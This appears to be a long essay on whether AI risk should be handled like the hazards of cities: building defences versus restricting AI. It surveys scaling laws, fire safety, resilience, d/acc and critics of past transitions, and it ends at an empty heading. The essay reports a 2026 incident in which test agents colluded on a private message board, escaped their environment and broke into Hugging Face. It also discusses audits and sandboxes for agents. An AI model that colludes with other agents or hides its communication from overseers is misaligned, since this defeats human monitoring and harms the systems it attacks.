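# Cities, farming and AI risk: would it have been a mistake to treat dense concentrations as dangerous?

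## The argument from cities

The argument from cities draws an analogy between cities and artificial intelligence. Crowded settlements brought epidemics, great fires and crime. Over several centuries, people responded with sewers, building codes and police forces while continuing to live in cities. Proponents of the argument grant that AI is dangerous, but they think the sensible response is to build protections around it, and that holding back from it would be a mistake. They usually direct the argument against proposals to slow, cap or pause AI development.

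"Concentration" here means many people, or many AI systems, packed closely enough that what happens to one quickly affects others. A "defensive institution" is a lasting arrangement that lowers a hazard without removing its source. A sewer system, for instance, keeps waste out of a city's drinking water, though people there still live crowded together and produce waste.

1. Concentrating people in cities was dangerous.
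2. The benefits of concentration were larger than the harms.
3. People could build defensive institutions that brought the harms down.
4. So avoiding concentration would have been a mistake.
5. AI resembles cities in these respects: it is dangerous, its benefits are larger than its harms, and people can build defences against the harms.
6. So people should build defences for AI too, and should not avoid it.

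The argument has no standard text, and most writers who use it give only some of the steps. Economists supply the historical half. The urban economist Edward Glaeser co-wrote a 2015 brief for the IGC, a research centre on growth in poorer countries. It accepts that urbanisation has often led to disease, crime and congestion, but replies that "this is not inevitable". It also warns that sewers and policing cost a great deal and that corrupt police do little good. Glaeser goes further in a separate paper on the megacities of poor countries, arguing that where government is weak, a large city may have to choose between "dictatorship and disorder". Step 3 therefore holds for governments with money and competence, but less clearly for others.

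Alexandros Washburn, a former chief urban designer of New York City, argues most explicitly from cities to AI. In Unfrozen's *Chatting with Barbarians*, a podcast episode about his 2026 book of the same name, he proposes to align AI agents the way people have aligned self-interested individuals for ten thousand years, by putting them through what every newcomer to a city goes through. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, and aligning it means making it work for human interests. Washburn acknowledges the danger. He begins with the incident of July 2026 in which agents under test at the AI company OpenAI set up a message board, got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. By his account, some agents were reluctant, others persuaded them, and 700 took part.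 This fits the definition of concentration given above, with software in place of people.

Washburn has also begun to test the idea. Common Edge's *An Urban Designer Wants to Civilize AI the Way Cities Create Citizens* describes MetaGotham, his simulated slice of Manhattan, where each agent has a short written constitution. One agent was instructed to build for the long term but kept trading plots, because trading paid better than building. This is only one anecdote from one simulation. It suggests that surroundings shape what agents do, as Washburn's argument requires, but also that a badly designed "city" would teach them bad habits. The essay also notes that most agents have little lasting memory, so they can hardly learn from the consequences of their choices.

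Other writers reach a similar conclusion from social science. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect intelligence to grow "like a city" out of many interacting minds, and they want digital counterparts of courts, markets and bureaucracies to govern it. They criticise policies that aim to prevent a single superhuman mind, which they think may never exist. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) likewise treats safety as partly a property of the institutions agents inhabit. After a workshop in August 2026, AI Frontiers published proposals for concrete defences: agent IDs, reports on how models behave once in use, and limits on what agents can do within financial systems. Jason Crawford of The Roots of Progress, who has also written a history of fire safety, asks people who favour progress to acknowledge AI's risks and plan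 how to solve them.

These writers use the city analogy in different ways. Step 5 compares AI to the city itself, as something dangerous and useful that people might have refused. Washburn compares AI agents to newcomers and treats the city as the remedy. Evidence about sewers helps someone who thinks of AI as a hazard like crowding, but someone who thinks of AI agents as new residents needs evidence about norms, courts and policing that also applies to software. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) reports that interacting agents have already behaved in deviant or unlawful ways, but it leaves open whether theories of human crime will explain this behavior.

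### Why density brings danger and benefit together

Contact between people does much of the work on both sides of the ledger. An infection passes from person to person, and so does a useful technique. A pickpocket needs a supply of strangers, and so does a shopkeeper. (Fire is a partial exception, since it passes between buildings.)

The opportunities grow faster than the population, because n people can form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. A village of 150 has 11,175 possible pairs, and a town of 10,000 has 49,995,000. The town has about 67 times as many people as the village but about 4,470 times as many possible pairs.

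The number of real contacts grows much more slowly than the number of possible pairs, because people have limited time and mostly deal with those nearby. Suppose each person can maintain 50 relationships. The village then has at most 3,750 relationships, a third of its possible pairs, and the town has at most 250,000, or 0.5% of its possible pairs. With this limit, the maximum number of relationships grows only in proportion to population.

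Density still matters under that ceiling, because it changes who knows whom. In *Networks of agglomeration*, Tokita (2026) simulated 1,000 individuals and varied only the space they occupied. Individuals preferred to form ties with those who were nearby and those who already had many ties, up to a personal limit. When they lived far apart, they formed separate local cliques. Once the typical distance between them fell to about the range of everyday encounters, a single network with a tightly connected core replaced the cliques over a narrow band of densities. Anything that needs only one exposure to spread, such as a disease or a piece of news, reached a majority sooner in the denser populations. Norms, which people tend to adopt only after several acquaintances have done so, spread no faster but reached more people, and more reliably. The model has no police, doctors or money, but it shows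 that closeness alone can speed up an infection and a useful rumour by the same route.

### The scaling law and its critics

The best-known attempt to measure the link in real cities is by Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*. They fitted many kinds of urban data to one formula:

Y = cN^b

In the equation Y = cN^b, N is a city's population, Y is the city's total of some quantity, such as wages or crimes, c is a constant that sets the general level, and b is the exponent. If b equals 1, the quantity per person is the same in large and small cities. If b is above 1, larger cities have more of it per person, which is called superlinear scaling. If b is 1.15, for example, doubling the population multiplies the total by 2^1.15, or about 2.22, and the amount per person by 2^0.15, or about 1.11, an increase of 11%. A city ten times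 as large has about 41% more per person.

| Quantity (United States) | Exponent b | 95% interval | Per person, in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wages, 2002 | 1.12 | 1.09–1.13 | 9% more |
| New patents, 2001 | 1.27 | 1.25–1.29 | 21% more |
| Serious crimes, 2003 | 1.16 | 1.11–1.18 | 12% more |
| New AIDS cases, 2002–2003 | 1.23 | 1.18–1.29 | 17% more |

Infrastructure grew more slowly than population. Road surface in German cities had an exponent of 0.83, so larger cities needed less road per person. The exponents for wages, inventions, crime and disease were close together, which Bettencourt and colleagues took as a sign that one social process produces them all. These exponents also fit the point about limited contacts. The exponent b would be close to 2 if output followed the number of possible pairs, and 1 if everyone had a fixed number of equally productive contacts.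 The measured values are much closer to 1.

The constant c matters as much to the argument from cities as the exponent does. A better police force or a new drug can lower c, which reduces crime or disease in every city without changing the exponent. A crime exponent of 1.16 is therefore not evidence against step 3, but it does suggest that large cities will keep needing more defence per head than small ones.

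The same paper also poses a difficulty for anyone who cites it in favour of growth. In its growth equation, when b is above 1, population grows faster than exponentially and would become infinite in a finite time. Resources run short before then, so a city needs a major innovation to avoid stagnation or collapse. It then needs further major innovations at ever shorter intervals.

Estimates of the exponents depend on where researchers draw each city's boundary, and Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) tested how much that choice matters in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*. They built cities for England and Wales out of 8,850 small census areas, varying the density an area needed to count as urban and the share of commuters that tied a suburb to its centre, which gave them more than 20,000 alternative maps. On most measures, including total income, b stayed close to 1 whichever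 map they used. For patents, the exponent was superlinear when they included settlements above 10,000 people, but consistent with 1 when they included only those above 50,000. University and business towns such as Cambridge produced the most patents for their size, rather than the largest cities.

A later review, *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019), notes that some quantities can be superlinear or sublinear depending on how a city is defined, and calls this "a serious problem". *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that the result also depends on the statistical method. Even a perfectly measured exponent compares different cities at about the same date, and one city that doubles over fifty years need not follow the same curve.

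The critics have the stronger case on precise universal numbers, although Arcaute and colleagues used census, income, land-use and patent data and so did not test the figures for crime and disease. But the argument from cities requires that cities were both dangerous and worth having, which doesn't depend on b being 1.15. The evidence for this is mostly historical.

### The earlier concentration: farming

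People began crowding together before there were cities. The agricultural transition, the shift from foraging to farming, began about 12,000 years ago and took millennia to spread. Farming tied people to fields and stores of grain, let many more of them live on the same land, and in time fed people who grew no food. Uruk in southern Mesopotamia, which many scholars regard as the first true city, began to grow rapidly in the fourth millennium BCE. Tokita recounts that it reached as many as 50,000 residents within a few square kilometres. One of the earliest known writing systems appeared there as an accounting tool. Farming is relevant to the dispute about AI because, judged from today, it looks like an even larger success than the city, although many early farmers seem to have been less healthy than foragers.

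### How an argument by analogy works, and how it fails

An argument by analogy draws a conclusion about an unfamiliar case, the target, from a familiar one, the source. Here the source is cities and the target is AI. The source had certain features and a certain outcome, the target shares those features, and so one should expect the same outcome. This inference is only as good as the connection between the features and the outcome. Cities and AI data centres both use a great deal of electricity, for example, but nothing about safety follows from that. For the argument to work, AI must share whatever made it possible to defend cities.

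An opponent can therefore challenge the argument in several ways. Its account of cities may be wrong. Perhaps sewers and police did less than people suppose, and death and crime fell for other reasons. Or the account may be right, but AI may lack the feature that made cities safe. That feature may have been trial and error. When a city burned, people survived, inside it or elsewhere, who could study the fire and rebuild in brick. Trial and error would not be available if AI could cause an irrecoverable loss, meaning a harm so large that it leaves no one able to learn from it and rebuild.

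The choice of precedent is also open to challenge. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses precedents from many fields to argue the opposite, that artificial superintelligence threatens catastrophe. Someone free to choose the precedent can reach almost any verdict, and using a longer list does not fully solve this problem. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) reviews upheavals including writing, the printing press, the Black Death and nuclear weapons, and finds that societies eventually absorbed every one. But people can only list upheavals that someone survived to record, so any such list will look encouraging, whatever the odds were beforehand. Makrehchi does not rely on the list alone, and expects AI to be governable in its ordinary effects while carrying extreme risks at the margin.

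### What "mistake" can mean

Step 4 is that avoiding cities would have been a mistake, but that depends partly on whom we consider. Glaeser (2020), in *Urbanization and its Discontents*, a largely admiring account of what cities produce, reports that an American child whose parents were at the 25th percentile of income can expect to reach about the 44th as an adult in the least dense metropolitan areas and about the 40th in the densest. These are averages for places and do not prove that density holds children back. Glaeser also counts lower crime as a public success, but one that came with mass incarceration. The people harmed by incarceration were often not the ones who benefited most from the lower crime.

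The answer also depends on the period. Before modern sanitation, death rates in many cities exceeded those in the countryside, a gap known as the urban mortality penalty. A migrant who died of a fever within a year of arriving gained nothing from waterworks built a century later, though the migrant's great-grandchildren might have. Glaeser observes that cities typically grow before the public sector catches up. The defence lag is the time between the first serious harm from a hazard and a defence that works against it. A judgement that considers only the period after the lag leaves out most of the harm.

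A choice can turn out well without having been wise when people made it. Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes without endorsing the worry that humanity has gained from change so far but "maybe we just got lucky". Few of the people who moved to early cities could have known that sewers would follow. Hindsight makes this hard to see. Aeon's *Should we rein cities in or embrace their biomorphic growth* criticises scholars for reasoning that makes urbanisation seem desirable, or even inevitable, after the fact.

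Most importantly, whether it would have been a mistake to treat cities as dangerous depends on the alternative. The argument is most persuasive if the alternative is that everyone stays in villages for ever, and much weaker against other alternatives. A town could have grown more slowly, or built its drains before filling its tenements, and a historian can think that would have been a better choice without wishing that London had never existed. The same holds for AI. Common Edge presents Washburn's city as an alternative to a pause, on the ground that a pause provides time but no plan for using it. But a pause that lasts until particular defences are working is consistent with all of steps 1 to 4.

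## The case for building defences instead of avoiding concentration

People who would rather build defences than hold back need to show that societies do build defences while living with a hazard, and that waiting would do more harm than it prevented. The fact that cities turned out well is not enough on its own. Jason Crawford has done the most to argue the first point, and the economist Robin Hanson the second. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to show both, as does Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain. Only Crawford bases his case mainly on cities, specifically on urban fires.

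### How cities stopped burning down

In *No silver bullet* (The Roots of Progress), Crawford lists cities that burned, from Rome in AD 64 to Tokyo in 1923. London appears three times and Boston four. Fires that destroy whole blocks are now rare, and he sets out to explain why.

Fire is a chain reaction, in which burning timber heats the timber beside it until that burns too. If a fire doubles in size every two minutes, a crew that arrives after ten minutes instead of twenty faces a fire one thirty-second as large, because it has doubled five fewer times. This is why Crawford treats alarms as seriously as pumps.

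He begins with firefighting. For most of history people worked pumps by hand and passed buckets from the nearest river. The hose, invented in the late 1600s, let them put water on the base of a fire, and steam and diesel engines later threw it higher and faster. Those engines needed more water than household mains could deliver, so engineers worked out pressures, nozzle sizes and hydrant spacing, and cities upgraded their supply. Early volunteer crews were often rowdy and untrained, and there is a story of two rival teams fist-fighting at a fire. In the 19th century professional departments with almost military discipline took over.

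Fire alarms also improved. A watchman had to run, shout or ring a bell. The telegraph and telephone were faster, but a telephone line could be busy, which is why the United States created the 911 emergency number. Smoke detectors could raise the alarm without anyone having to notice the fire, and automatic sprinklers could start putting it out as soon as they detected it.

Fewer open flames meant fewer fires to fight. Medieval townspeople had to cover their hearths at a set hour, and the word "curfew" comes from the French for "cover the fire". Electric light and heating later replaced many flames, but at first they increased the risk of fire because the wiring and appliances were shoddy. Fire insurers responded by founding Underwriters Laboratories, which wrote standards, tested products and certified the ones that passed. Buyers came to value its label. Arson now causes more fires than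 electronics or appliances do.

Underwriters Laboratories is the example from this history that transfers most easily to AI. The insurers had money at stake and paid for the testing themselves, and nobody had to ban electricity. Insurers could do the same for AI agents. But an insurer learns from many small losses and can cover only losses smaller than its capital. It has much less reason to study a disaster that would bankrupt it whatever it did.

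Removing fuel is safer than trying to prevent every spark, which Crawford compares to lining up dominoes and hoping that nobody tips the first. Builders moved from wood to brick, stone and concrete, and building codes set wall thicknesses, tests for materials and height limits for buildings that were not fireproof. By the early 1900s many fires stayed inside one building, but the people inside it were still in danger. After the Iroquois Theatre fire of 1903 and the Triangle Shirtwaist fire of 1911, reformers concentrated on escape: enough exits for everyone, unlocked doors that open outwards, and furnishings that resist burning.

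This is called defence in depth, which means using several imperfect layers of protection so that one failure does not cause disaster. If four layers each stop 70% of the fires that reach them, about 8 fires in 1,000 get past all four (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). This calculation is correct only if the layers fail independently, but an earthquake can start fires, break the water mains and block the streets at the same time. Similarly, if an AI company uses one model to write code, watch for misbehaviour and review the alarms, one flaw in that model could defeat every layer.

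Crawford expects AI safety to come about in the same gradual way, from a mixture of products, techniques and norms. He complains that some people in AI safety dismiss any proposal that would not hold against the most powerful AI imaginable. He grants that half-measures can give false comfort, that weaknesses often stay hidden until a disaster, and that some disasters may be too large to learn from. He still finds the attitude counterproductive and would embrace "every idea that can provide any increment of security".

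That rule may justify more than opponents of restraint want. A six-month pause or a cap on the size of new models might also provide an increment of security, and nothing in the history of fire counts against trying them. Several of the layers Crawford describes were prohibitions. The curfew forbade uncovered fires at night, and the codes forbade tall buildings that would burn. Cities stayed dense but gave up some ways of building and heating. Crawford doesn't measure how much each layer contributed, and by his dates they took centuries to assemble.

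### Resilience and the pace of change

Defenders of the city approach would worry less about those centuries if AI spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it will in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that this doesn't require technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

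Their argument about speed depends on separating several stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and organisations then decide whether to adopt those products, and their use spreads through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not change society suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades, and they think more and more of people's paid work will consist of controlling AI in the meantime.

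Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that governments should reduce their uncertainty about AI and make resilience the main approach to catastrophic risk. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. A hospital that can run on paper records can keep working whatever caused its computers to fail. They also warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because the likely harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. A licensing system that limited AI to a few approved firms, for example, could increase inequality.

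A short calculation shows what this warning depends on. Let p be the probability that AI is the uncontrollable kind, L the loss that restriction would prevent in that case, and C the cost of restriction if AI is normal. Restriction is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)C

If p is 5%, L has to be more than 19 times C. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on C. They don't estimate p, but they call superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, which suggests a very low p. They also say they are describing the median outcome, which reveals little about L because L depends on the worst cases. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) objects that resilience is useless if humanity goes extinct. People who disagree about resilience often agree on its uses but not on p.

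Kapoor and Narayanan have since restated the position more urgently, with Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three announce a research organisation called STABL and call for "dramatic institutional change". This is consistent with the earlier essay, which argued against drastic controls on the technology, because the reforms they want are to the institutions around it. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and treat alignment as only one of a broad set of defences. They call resilience the most neglected of these.

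The missing quadrant is on a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational habit. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, according to the paper, because they see slowing the development of AI capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. People who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them score low on the first and high on the second.

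Kapoor and colleagues want more people who score high on both. In their medical example, an enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptic's reply but ask how to make trials faster and more efficient. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections beyond aligning models and keeping them out of the wrong hands. City governments have faced the same constraint. They could not keep out every careless or malicious person, so they needed walls and exits that worked when someone careless got in.

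Evidence about the pace of change is mixed. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core functions of critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people can guard against the risks. They too propose a resilience agenda, but if they are right, slow adoption will not give power and water companies the time that Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Capabilities have advanced even faster, from the chatbots of 2024 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks like proofs, where success is easy to check, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Both results are what one would expect if the gap is real, but they don't show how long it will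 last.

### Speeding up defensive technology

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that society will have time to adapt, and Buterin wants to create that time by developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that technology has done so much good that even a decade's delay means losing enormous benefits. The world wars and the Spanish flu appear as dips in a much larger rise on a chart of life expectancy over the past century.

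He also thinks technology often repairs the damage it causes, but only when people work to make that happen. London's Great Smog of 1952 was terrible, though the air was even more polluted in the late 19th century, when people accepted it as normal. The air then improved for decades because people worked to clean it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became good because people worried about the climate and paid for the research. The ozone example weakens the case against restrictions, since the protocol worked by phasing out the harmful chemicals.

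Buterin calls his programme d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means that society should speed up some technologies more than others. He aims to shift the offence–defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending. In *d/acc* (2025), he adds that nobody should have to hand more power to a central authority for this protection. Where attacking is easy, he expects a period of fighting and then rule by the strongest. He wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

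He illustrates this with an imagined epidemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air. Within a day of scientists identifying the virus, people can update a pocket device to detect it, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. About 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak is over in two months.

Simple arithmetic shows why a combination like this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Filtered air halves that to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows. Masks and staying at home then cut it by another 40%, to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would bring about 5,770 new cases at 1.5, but about 35 at 0.9. Masks and staying at home would not be enough alone either, since they would only cut three to 1.8. Buterin's epidemic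 is fictional, so it isn't evidence about real viruses, but in it clean air protects people from infected breath much as sewers protected them from infected waste.

A weakness of defensive acceleration is that attackers may benefit from the same research. A model that finds software flaws helps both the owner who repairs them and the thief who exploits them. Buterin proposes choosing tools that are more useful for building and protecting than for destroying. Air filters easily meet this standard, but many AI systems either don't meet it or do so only if defenders get them first.

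### Fear of AI and fear of change

Hanson doubts that the people calling for restraint have identified a special danger in AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 blog post, he says that four decades among futurists have taught him that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. He thinks chatbots frightened the public by giving it an unusually vivid glimpse of the future.

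Hanson bases this on three assumptions: human cultures can vary a great deal, they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years, and that pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all three hold, our descendants will soon have values unlike ours even if nobody builds another AI, and some of us may live to be in conflict with them. He says the future "was never going to be aligned". He thinks the most feared AI scenario, in which a single system suddenly improves itself and conquers everyone, differs from this mainly because it would happen faster, it would come about "via metal and math", and the AI would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans.

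Hanson concludes that if most change has been good, we owe it partly to people's ignorance of what was coming. If they had understood, they would probably have voted against most of it. A villager who had seen London during the plague of 1665 could easily have voted against cities. Hanson fears that voters will stop AI, then the next large change, and so on until progress ends.

This is a good explanation of why people might exaggerate a danger, but it can't show that they have, because a fear that starts from dislike of change can still be correct. The explanation also fits some of the worriers badly. Buterin is as enthusiastic about technology as anyone in this debate, and he singles out AI for special caution. A reader replied under Hanson's post that he and his friends welcome new technology in general but think superhuman AI could end the human race. Another pointed out that "all humans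 die" seems an important difference between the two futures. Hanson asks in response how sure anyone is that human descendants, after a thousand years' worth of cultural change in a decade, would spare the previous generation. That doubt makes the human future look worse without making the AI future look better.

In his essay on which AI fears are reasonable, he puts the probability of a sudden takeover at much less than one percent. It would require an unusually large technical advance that improves many abilities at once and stays secret within one project, and the AI's goals would also have to change radically without its owners noticing. Because this estimate addresses the danger itself, it supports his policy better than his theory of fear does, though someone with no fear of change could still dispute it.

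### Institutions for populations of AI agents

Hanson's takeover scenario centres on one powerful system. Washburn's proposal to civilise AI agents as a city civilises newcomers deals with many systems, and some AI researchers have begun to work out institutions for that case. They start from what they call the patchwork hypothesis, which is that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, might first appear in a group of more limited agents with complementary skills. One agent might search, another write code and a third buy computing power, and together they could do what none of them could do alone. Testing each agent separately could then miss dangers that arise when they work together.

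These researchers propose a sandbox economy, a marketplace in which agents deal with one another under rules that people set. The operators can seal it off from the outside world or make it semi-permeable, so that only approved transactions cross the boundary. They also keep records that auditors can inspect. Reputation gives agents a reason to behave, because other agents will avoid those known to cheat. Market rules can also make harmful conduct expensive. For instance, if automated requests threaten to overwhelm a service, a fee that rises with each request will slow them without anyone having to judge each agent's motives.

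These measures closely resemble a merchant town's gates, account books and gossip about who pays debts. But reputation works on people partly because a person can't easily become someone else. An agent's operator can delete it and start a fresh copy under a new name, so a reputation system for agents needs identities that are hard to replace or that can be traced to a person or company. Audits also require agents to do business where auditors can see it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used their own message board, so an audit of the official channels would have missed the messages on it.

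A sealed sandbox is also a restriction. Its designers let agents work in large numbers, which is the concentration that worries people, but not on the open internet. Both opponents of pauses and people who want a pause until the sandbox is secure can support this.

### Whether to restrict anything

Authors who favour defences disagree most about restrictions on AI itself. Hanson is the least willing to accept them. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he regrets that society restrained nuclear energy, genetic engineering and "creative financial assets". Without that restraint, he writes, there might have been a few more accidents but a better world overall, with flying cars. His inclusion of finance is hard to accept after the crash of 2008. More importantly, his argument depends on society being able to recover from each accident and enjoy the gains.

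In *d/acc*, Buterin discusses nuclear weapons rather than Hanson's example of power stations. He counts non-proliferation as a success so far, although he believes that slowing technology cannot work forever, because whoever cheats gets ahead. Governments have tried, with some success, to allow nuclear power while limiting nuclear weapons. Those who want to restrict AI selectively would need a similar dividing line, which may be harder to find when one general-purpose model can help with both a vaccine and a cyberattack.

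Buterin also makes AI an exception to his optimism. In *My techno-optimism*, he calls it a new type of mind that could overtake ours, and warns that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors to rebuild. Critics from the AI safety community told him that his defences would take decades to build, while superintelligence might arrive within about six years. In his 2025 essay, he called this the most compelling argument against his position and set out which rules he would support if the critics were right.

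His first choice is legal liability. Users, companies that offer AI as a service and developers could all have to pay for harm. He would also consider liability for anyone whose equipment an AI takes over on the way to a catastrophe, much like fining a landlord whose neglected building let a fire spread. He prefers liability to rules based on how much a model costs to train, because such rules go out of date quickly. California's SB-1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for models costing over $100 million to train, already looked fragile to him after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for $6 million. He also expects governments to exempt their armed forces from any safety rule, although he considers militaries the most likely source of a disaster.

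If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that lets them run only if they receive a signature each week from each of three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could shut down one company's chips while keeping a rival's running. Consumer laptops would be exempt.

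Kapoor and his co-authors take a position between these two. They agree that slowing change can buy valuable time, but object when keeping things as they are becomes the goal. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Crawford's essay doesn't propose restricting AI, but he welcomes every increment of security, which leaves room for restrictions.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Steven Pinker, a psychologist known for his books on human progress, calls most AI disaster scenarios preposterous. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) also opens by challenging such scenarios, quoting a passage from the forecast *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote that forecast, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker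 begins by disputing the plausibility of such claims. He does not cite there what sewers, courts or fire brigades achieved, although his work on progress might lead readers to expect that argument. Readers he persuades will see less need for defences against extinction, but they will have no new reason to trust the existing ones.

Alexander has also defended a plan for careful AI companies to race ahead of their rivals, pause at the point of danger, make their system safe and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin rejects this plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), though with only "medium confidence". He argues that every group that believes itself to be the good one could adopt the same plan, and then all of them would accelerate. His chip scheme would instead spread the decision among several international bodies. But manufacturers would have to build the component into their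 chips before an emergency, so governments that prefer to wait for a clear warning before restricting AI would have to decide on the hardware well before that warning.

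## The case that great transitions harmed the people who lived through them

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to earlier technological revolutions and find the comparison fairly reassuring. In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the risk researcher David Manheim accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that farming and industry made later generations better off but harmed most of the people alive at the time. He estimates that the harm lasted around 10,000 years for farming and closer to 100 for industry.

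Manheim doesn't dispute the eventual gains, but he thinks the people in the middle of a transition had no reason to care about them. The argument from cities is that the benefits of concentration were larger than the harms. If Manheim is right, that is true only when the total includes benefits to the distant descendants of the people who were harmed.

His account of farming is that it produced more food and therefore more people, while ordinary farmers were malnourished and the wealthy gained from larger populations and the wars they made possible. Industry gave consumers cheap goods, but factory workers faced injuries and smoke, and death rates in industrial towns rose. (He also writes that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, which is much too high. A third is closer to the share of workers, not people, with jobs in industry of any kind, including mines and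 small workshops.)

Manheim knows that his first two examples are the ones that suggested the theory, so he looked for more. He asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history, and it listed farming, writing, metalworking, fossil-fuelled industry, and a bundle of electricity, computing and telecommunications. He then asked whether someone could plausibly argue that each had been bad for most of the people it first affected, and ChatGPT produced an argument for all five. When he had asked neutrally about near-term effects, it had listed only benefits. Manheim discloses this and calls his question leading.

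Having a chatbot argue that these transitions did harm adds little, since it can make a plausible case for almost anything. The claim that writing harmed people at first is reasonable, because early scribes mostly served palaces and tax collectors. Iron is a weaker example, because it gave people better ploughs straight away as well as better swords. Electricity is the weakest, since, as a reader pointed out, it was useful at once to the people who got connected. The argument therefore has to rest mostly on farming and industry.

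### Exceptions and odds

Some technologies were good from the beginning. Manheim names vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control, and adds refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles as likely cases. He argues that these help people directly, as a vaccine protects the person who receives it. Technologies that change how people produce things or coordinate tend to strengthen those who are already powerful, which may harm others. Some early vaccines did harm, such as one against the respiratory virus RSV that made the disease worse, but he counts these as technologies that failed, not ones that worked and still did damage.

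Supporters of the city argument want more protections like sewers and vaccines, so his exceptions support their case. They could accept his whole account of history and conclude that society should speed up the development of protective technologies, as Buterin proposes. AI is hard to classify as protective or harmful because the same model can help design a vaccine and put an office's staff out of work.

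Manheim extends the trend to AI. If the bad period shrank from 10,000 years to 100, it might shrink next to about a year, though that year could be terrible. Two past transitions are too few to establish such a trend. If it did hold, more of the harm could be compensated. The first farmers did not live to see the benefits of farming, and nobody can now compensate the people its spread harmed. If AI's bad period lasted a year or even ten, most of the people it harmed would still be alive afterwards and governments could compensate them, though not those who had died. Manheim mentions biological weapons and nuclear war as events that would make even a brief transition unacceptable, so his case depends more on how severe the harm is than on how long it lasts.

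Manheim offers 2:1 odds, or about 67%, on a fairly narrow prediction. If transhumanists, who favour using technology to transform human life, agree in 2040 that superintelligence has brought at least a moderately good future, he expects wide agreement that AI was clearly harmful on balance for some period along the way. A few bad weeks would be enough to make him right, and someone who accepts the prediction could still want to build AI as fast as possible.

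### Whether modern institutions would do better

Another reader replied that societies now have better institutions. Oil has ruined some countries with weak governments, but Norway already had a strong one when it found oil. A modern democracy might absorb AI as Norway absorbed its oil wealth. Manheim answered that oil is a much smaller part of Norway's economy than of the economies it ruined. But he agreed that institutions matter, and that regulation eventually stopped the worst abuses of the industrial revolution.

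Britain in the 1810s is a difficult case for the reply, because it too had a parliament, courts and newspapers. According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* (2026), when the Luddites, mostly skilled textile workers, began smashing the machines that were replacing them, the government sent around 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north, and Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence. For about three decades before the 1840s, productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards did not, a period some economic historians call Engels' Pause. Few working men could vote, and Britain's institutions, though strong enough to act, mostly acted in other people's interests.

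There were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, at a time when textiles employed as many as a million people. Transformer argues that this was because far more people stood to gain from cheap cloth than to lose by it. It predicts that opposition to AI will fail for a similar reason: lawyers who lose work will complain, but their former clients will enjoy lower fees. It adds, however, that the writers, doctors and accountants who now fear for their jobs are a larger share of the population than skilled weavers were, and have much more influence over politics and the press.

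That influence might get them the compensation that the weavers never received, but it might also get them protection at the expense of everyone who can't afford a lawyer. Transformer observes that graduates in skilled jobs barely objected when supermarkets installed self-checkout machines. A displaced worker today can at least vote, and in most rich countries can claim unemployment benefit, which is progress since 1812. Whether that is enough depends on how many people need help at once.

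### What farming did to the first farmers

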